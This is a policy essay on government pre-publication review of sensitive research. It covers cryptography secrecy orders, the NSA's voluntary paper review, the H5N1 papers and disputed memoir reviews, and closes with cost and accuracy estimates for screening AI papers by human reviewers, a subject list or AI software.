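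Carl Nicolai, William Raike and two associates received an order the same year. They had developed a voice scrambler in a Seattle garage with their own money. Time reported that the device cost about $100, far less than similar ones, and that the NSA had offered them research contracts and then consulting work, which they refused.

The NSA's specialists disagreed about whether to keep the scrambler secret, according to the agency's declassified history, which is quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The research directorate and the directorate that protected American communications both opposed secrecy. One official, Howard Rosenblum, said it was too late for a secrecy order because so many similar systems were already public. The directorate that intercepted foreign messages still wanted an order. Inman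 chose to "err on the side of national security", but the government lifted the order that October after public protests.

These reviewers had access to secrets and understood the technology, so more expertise would not have settled their disagreement. Under Inman's rule, one worried office could override two that saw no danger. An agency that always sides with the worried office will miss few dangerous inventions but will also stop many harmless ones.

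The House Committee on Government Operations found similar problems across the patent system. Its report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), criticized defense agencies for delegating decisions about secrecy orders to junior staff. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. In one case, the Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application lasted until February 1975.

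The Army made a more obvious mistake in January 1987, when it requested a secrecy order for a method that had already been presented in several countries. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute had found a practical way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret code that established it. They applied for an American patent and then gave talks about the method in Israel, Europe and the United States in the summer of 1986. The Army made its request three days before the six-month deadline.

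Under the secrecy order, Shamir's team had to warn every American who knew of the work about possible prison terms. Shamir also told a conference committee that its referees had to destroy their copies of the paper. Pentagon spokesmen later said that the Army's evaluators would not have asked for the order if they had known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was public. Today, a reviewer who thought to search the internet would find that the work was public.

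Computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and the government withdrew the order within two days. Shamir thanked the agency for its help behind the scenes. The NSA's expertise probably helped here, but Landau warns against letting it do all the reviews, because another agency might need to correct the NSA.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, at Inman's request, to find a compromise between the NSA and researchers. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making authors submit their papers but rejected the idea, partly because the group, which had not sought security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

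In 1981 the group proposed a two-year trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their cryptography papers when they submitted them to journals. It would return each paper promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or accept the result.

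Davida, the group's only dissenter, doubted that reviewers could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also thought that businesses without good encryption were a greater risk to the country than published research.

The counts that the NSA and others released suggest that reviewers objected to few papers:

| Date | Papers submitted so far | NSA's response |
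|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 35 to 46, by different counts | Objected to two |
| 1988 | More than 500 | Asked for changes in "a small number" |
| 1989 | No total given | Approved about 93 percent |

Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year in the early 1980s, so even 35 submissions for review was a substantial share, and hundreds more followed. Pierce was therefore premature in arguing in 1984 that the scheme had failed because researchers were ignoring it.

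It is harder to tell whether the reviewers chose the right papers. The NSA did not publish its objections, and nobody outside the agency could check whether the papers it cleared had helped a foreign government. The agency worried about missing a "blockbuster", a paper so important that it could do serious damage before officials stopped it. The low rate of objections shows that review was tolerable for most authors, but it does not show that review protected any secrets.

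Most authors seem to have tolerated NSA review of their cryptography papers. The computing society ACM (1994) found no long-term chilling effect on research, and the National Research Council agreed in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). But the two findings are not independent, because the council relied on the ACM's report, which had relied partly on Landau's 1988 article. Landau also knew of at least one researcher who had withheld work because of an NSA request.

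### How the scheme faded

Ralph Merkle of Xerox wrote a paper in 1989 on fast, inexpensive software encryption. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it stay unpublished, but that an agency spokeswoman said there was no record of a review.

A referee gave a copy of Merkle's paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. Merkle objected, but it was too late to get the paper back. Xerox said it would not sue, and Gilmore had committed no crime. Other researchers soon found a weakness in one of the ciphers Merkle described, so open publication also helped show where his work needed improvement.

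The National Research Council described the voluntary scheme as still in effect in 1996, 15 years after it began as a two-year trial. It seems to have faded without a formal end. By 1996, cryptographers were posting papers online and had little reason to wait for the NSA when they could publish worldwide in an afternoon. Many also worked abroad, and the government was losing its fight to control encryption software.

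The scheme had also depended on conditions that Wallerstein thought unusual. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew one another, and the NSA used the science it was reviewing. AI research lacks these advantages except in small areas such as code-breaking. A reviewer who understands ciphers may know little about proteins, and no agency uses every kind of machine learning.

### The bird flu papers

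Reviewers can change their judgment considerably when they learn more, as they did with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately made forms of it that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

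That December, the federal biosecurity board unanimously advised leaving out key details. Its members feared that someone could use the methods and mutations to start a pandemic. Public accounts had encouraged the belief that Fouchier's virus was both highly contagious and deadly.

The revised papers made the viruses seem less dangerous. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die from it, although some others died after researchers put large doses directly into their windpipes. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid with most of its genes from the 2009 pandemic flu, and existing drugs and a vaccine worked against it. The board also heard that publication would help people who monitored wild viruses look for the mutations and warn health officials if several appeared together.

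Officials had meanwhile failed to find a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The board had assumed this could be done, so the choice was now closer to full publication or none.

When the board changed its advice in March 2012, it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper but voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had favored supporters of publication.

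The board had to make its first decision with incomplete information, and a delay of several months gave the authors time to clarify their results, so the reversal does not show that the first decision was careless. But even after months of study, secret briefings and discussions with the authors, the board's members still split two to one. A reviewer of AI research with two hours per paper would have far less information.

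### Delay and inconsistency in current review

The government has set deadlines for current reviews but has published few figures on how often reviewers meet them. In *Why a pre-publication review?*, guidance archived in 2008, the NSA advised authors to allow at least 30 working days. The period for a private technical paper is now 20 business days.

Two of the former officials who sued in *Edgar v. Haines* reported longer waits, of about seven and 11 months. Both had written books on politically sensitive subjects, and people with grievances are more likely to sue, so their waits are a poor guide to how long review of an average technical paper would take. But they show how long a review can last when the author cannot enforce a deadline.

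Courts and authors have also exposed many disagreements between reviewers. The CIA first demanded 339 cuts to Victor Marchetti's book and gave up about half when he and his publisher resisted. A trial judge found that officials had proved fewer than 30 of the remaining 168 passages to be classified, but an appeals court held that the judge had required too much proof.

In 2010 the Army cleared Anthony Shaffer's memoir of the war in Afghanistan. The Defense Intelligence Agency then objected, and the Pentagon paid about $47,000 to buy and destroy roughly 9,500 printed copies. Reviewers blacked out 433 passages for a new edition but decided in 2013 that 198 of them were no longer classified. Advance copies of the original had already reached readers, who could compare the two versions and read what officials had blacked out.

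Two officials in the same White House office disagreed about whether John Bolton's manuscript contained classified information. Ellen Knight, the National Security Council's senior prepublication reviewer, spent about four months on it and concluded in April 2020 that it did not. Another official then reviewed the same text and concluded that it did. Political pressure may explain much of the disagreement, but it could also affect a review of research that embarrassed the government or an important contractor.

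The physicist Kenneth Ford's experience was closer to that of a scientific author. He had worked on the first hydrogen bomb and submitted his history of it to the Department of Energy for review. Reviewers asked for about 60 changes, affecting roughly a tenth of the text. Ford thought most of the information had long been public, and he published the book in 2015 with only minor changes. The department took no action, perhaps because it no longer thought the passages dangerous or did not want to draw more attention to them.

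### Papers that authors never write

Reviewers keep no record of papers that their rules discouraged. There seems to be no good survey of how many researchers with a lifelong duty to submit their work for review avoid certain subjects. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as a cryptographer who, according to Pierce, refused an NSF grant for fear of NSA control.

The 1980 dispute over grants gives a rough idea of how review burdened authors who stayed. NSF approved Leonard Adleman's grant that December but added a clause letting the government review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. MIT objected to the wording for Ronald Rivest's grant because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. Negotiations continued until September 1981, more than a year after the NSA first raised concerns, so Rivest lost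 time before there was any paper to review.

Companies may have other reasons to comply. Gilmore said that people close to Xerox had told him it withheld Merkle's paper to protect its business with the NSA. Xerox denied this. An outsider who knows only that a paper wasn't published can't tell whether the reason was deterrence or an ordinary business decision, so any estimate of the deterrent effect is likely to be poor.

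### Screening 100,000 papers

Reviewers of AI papers would also have to find a very small number of dangerous papers among many harmless ones. Suppose authors write 100,000 AI papers a year, of which 20 are dangerous enough to withhold. Reviewers recognize 90 percent of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others:

- Dangerous papers caught: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Dangerous papers missed: 20 − 18 = 2
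- Harmless papers flagged: 99,980 × 0.05 = 4,999

Only 18 of the 5,017 flagged papers would be dangerous, or about one in 280. If reviewers wrongly flagged just 1 percent of harmless papers, they would still flag about 1,000 of them. Dangerous papers are so rare that even very good reviewers would flag mostly harmless ones.

At two hours per paper, the first reading would take 200,000 hours, so the office would need about 110 full-time reviewers, each working 1,800 hours a year. If each flagged paper then needed 40 hours of expert study, the office would need about 110 more.

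At $200,000 per reviewer, the first reading would cost about $22 million a year, or $1.2 million for each dangerous paper caught. A single attack on the banking system could cost far more. Recruiting would be a harder problem than salaries, because the first reading would need 110 people who understood the latest research and would rather review it than do it, and AI companies would offer most of them more money.

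Delay would probably be a bigger burden than reviewers' salaries. If every paper waited four weeks, the combined delay would be 7,700 years. If only flagged papers waited, it would be about 390 years. Most authors would therefore benefit more from a quick first reading than from a generous appeals process.

The assumed total of 100,000 papers is too low for a worldwide count. Stanford University's AI Index counted more than 242,000 computer science papers on AI in 2023, which would require about 270 first readers. The NeurIPS conference alone received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025. American institutions produced perhaps a tenth of the worldwide total in 2023, so a law that covered only them might require review of fewer than 100,000 papers, but it would miss most foreign work. AI systems that write papers could quickly push the number of papers above any of these counts.

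The assumed accuracy is more doubtful because no one has measured how well security reviewers recognize dangerous machine learning papers. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees independently judge 882 submissions for scientific merit, and they reached different decisions on 23 percent of them. Danger may be harder to judge than merit because it depends on what other people will do with the paper.

An agency would also struggle to test its reviewers. To estimate a 90 percent catch rate to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 140 papers already known to be dangerous. If it found 20 a year, collecting them would take seven years. It could use invented examples sooner, but reviewers might recognize those more easily than real discoveries.

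Patent officials have long avoided reading every application closely. In the mid-1980s, they received about 125,000 applications a year, sent about 6,000 to the Defense Department and issued secrecy orders on about 150. They chose which applications to send partly by crude signs of danger. Shamir's application went to all the defense agencies because it contained the phrase "potential military applications". An applicant might have avoided scrutiny for the same invention by leaving out such a phrase.

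### A narrow subject list or AI screening

Reviewers could reduce the work by reading only papers on a short list of subjects, such as attacks on widely used ciphers. The main cryptography preprint server now receives more than 2,000 papers a year, so suppose the list covers 2,000 papers and includes 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. Alternatively, an AI system could read all 100,000 papers and send the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose it flags 95 percent of the dangerous papers and 2 percent of the others. The table keeps the human reviewers' accuracy and reading time unchanged.

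| | Review everything | Subject list | AI reads first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that people read | 100,000 | 2,000 | About 2,020 |
| Dangerous papers caught | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Dangerous papers missed | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Harmless papers flagged | 4,999 | 99 | 100 |
| Full-time first readers | About 110 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

Limiting review to a list of subjects would exempt nearly all authors and let the government hire specialists in those subjects. About one flagged paper in ten would be dangerous, up from one in 280. But the list would miss dangerous papers on subjects nobody had expected, so it would be least likely to catch the most surprising discoveries.

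Some historical evidence supports short, precise lists. In Pierce's comparison of several voluntary censorship systems, the one for the American press in World War I largely failed because the same information appeared in publications that had not joined. In World War II, editors generally followed a narrow code that named the kinds of military information to withhold. However, the war also gave them a reason to comply, and they could recognize a ship's route more easily than a reviewer could recognize a dangerous theorem.

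The table shows even better results for AI screening, but they depend on people and the AI making different mistakes. A harmless paper that the AI flags by mistake may also mislead a person, for the same reason. If human reviewers wrongly flagged 25 percent of the harmless papers the AI sent them, rather than 5 percent, they would flag 500 harmless papers instead of 100, and only about one in 30 flagged papers would be dangerous.

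The 95 percent catch rate is also a guess. A system trained on past dangerous papers would have few examples to learn from, and authors could test different wordings until one passed. Anthropic expects even its cryptography safeguards to make mistakes, as Grubbs notes, and those cover a much narrower subject than all of AI.

An AI system could spare authors a long wait by clearing most papers within minutes. The government would have to protect the manuscripts it collected, since a spy who broke into the system could find the most dangerous ones already sorted from the rest. Authors could avoid creating that collection by running the screening software on their own computers and sending officials only the papers it flagged, but the government would then have to trust them to report the results.
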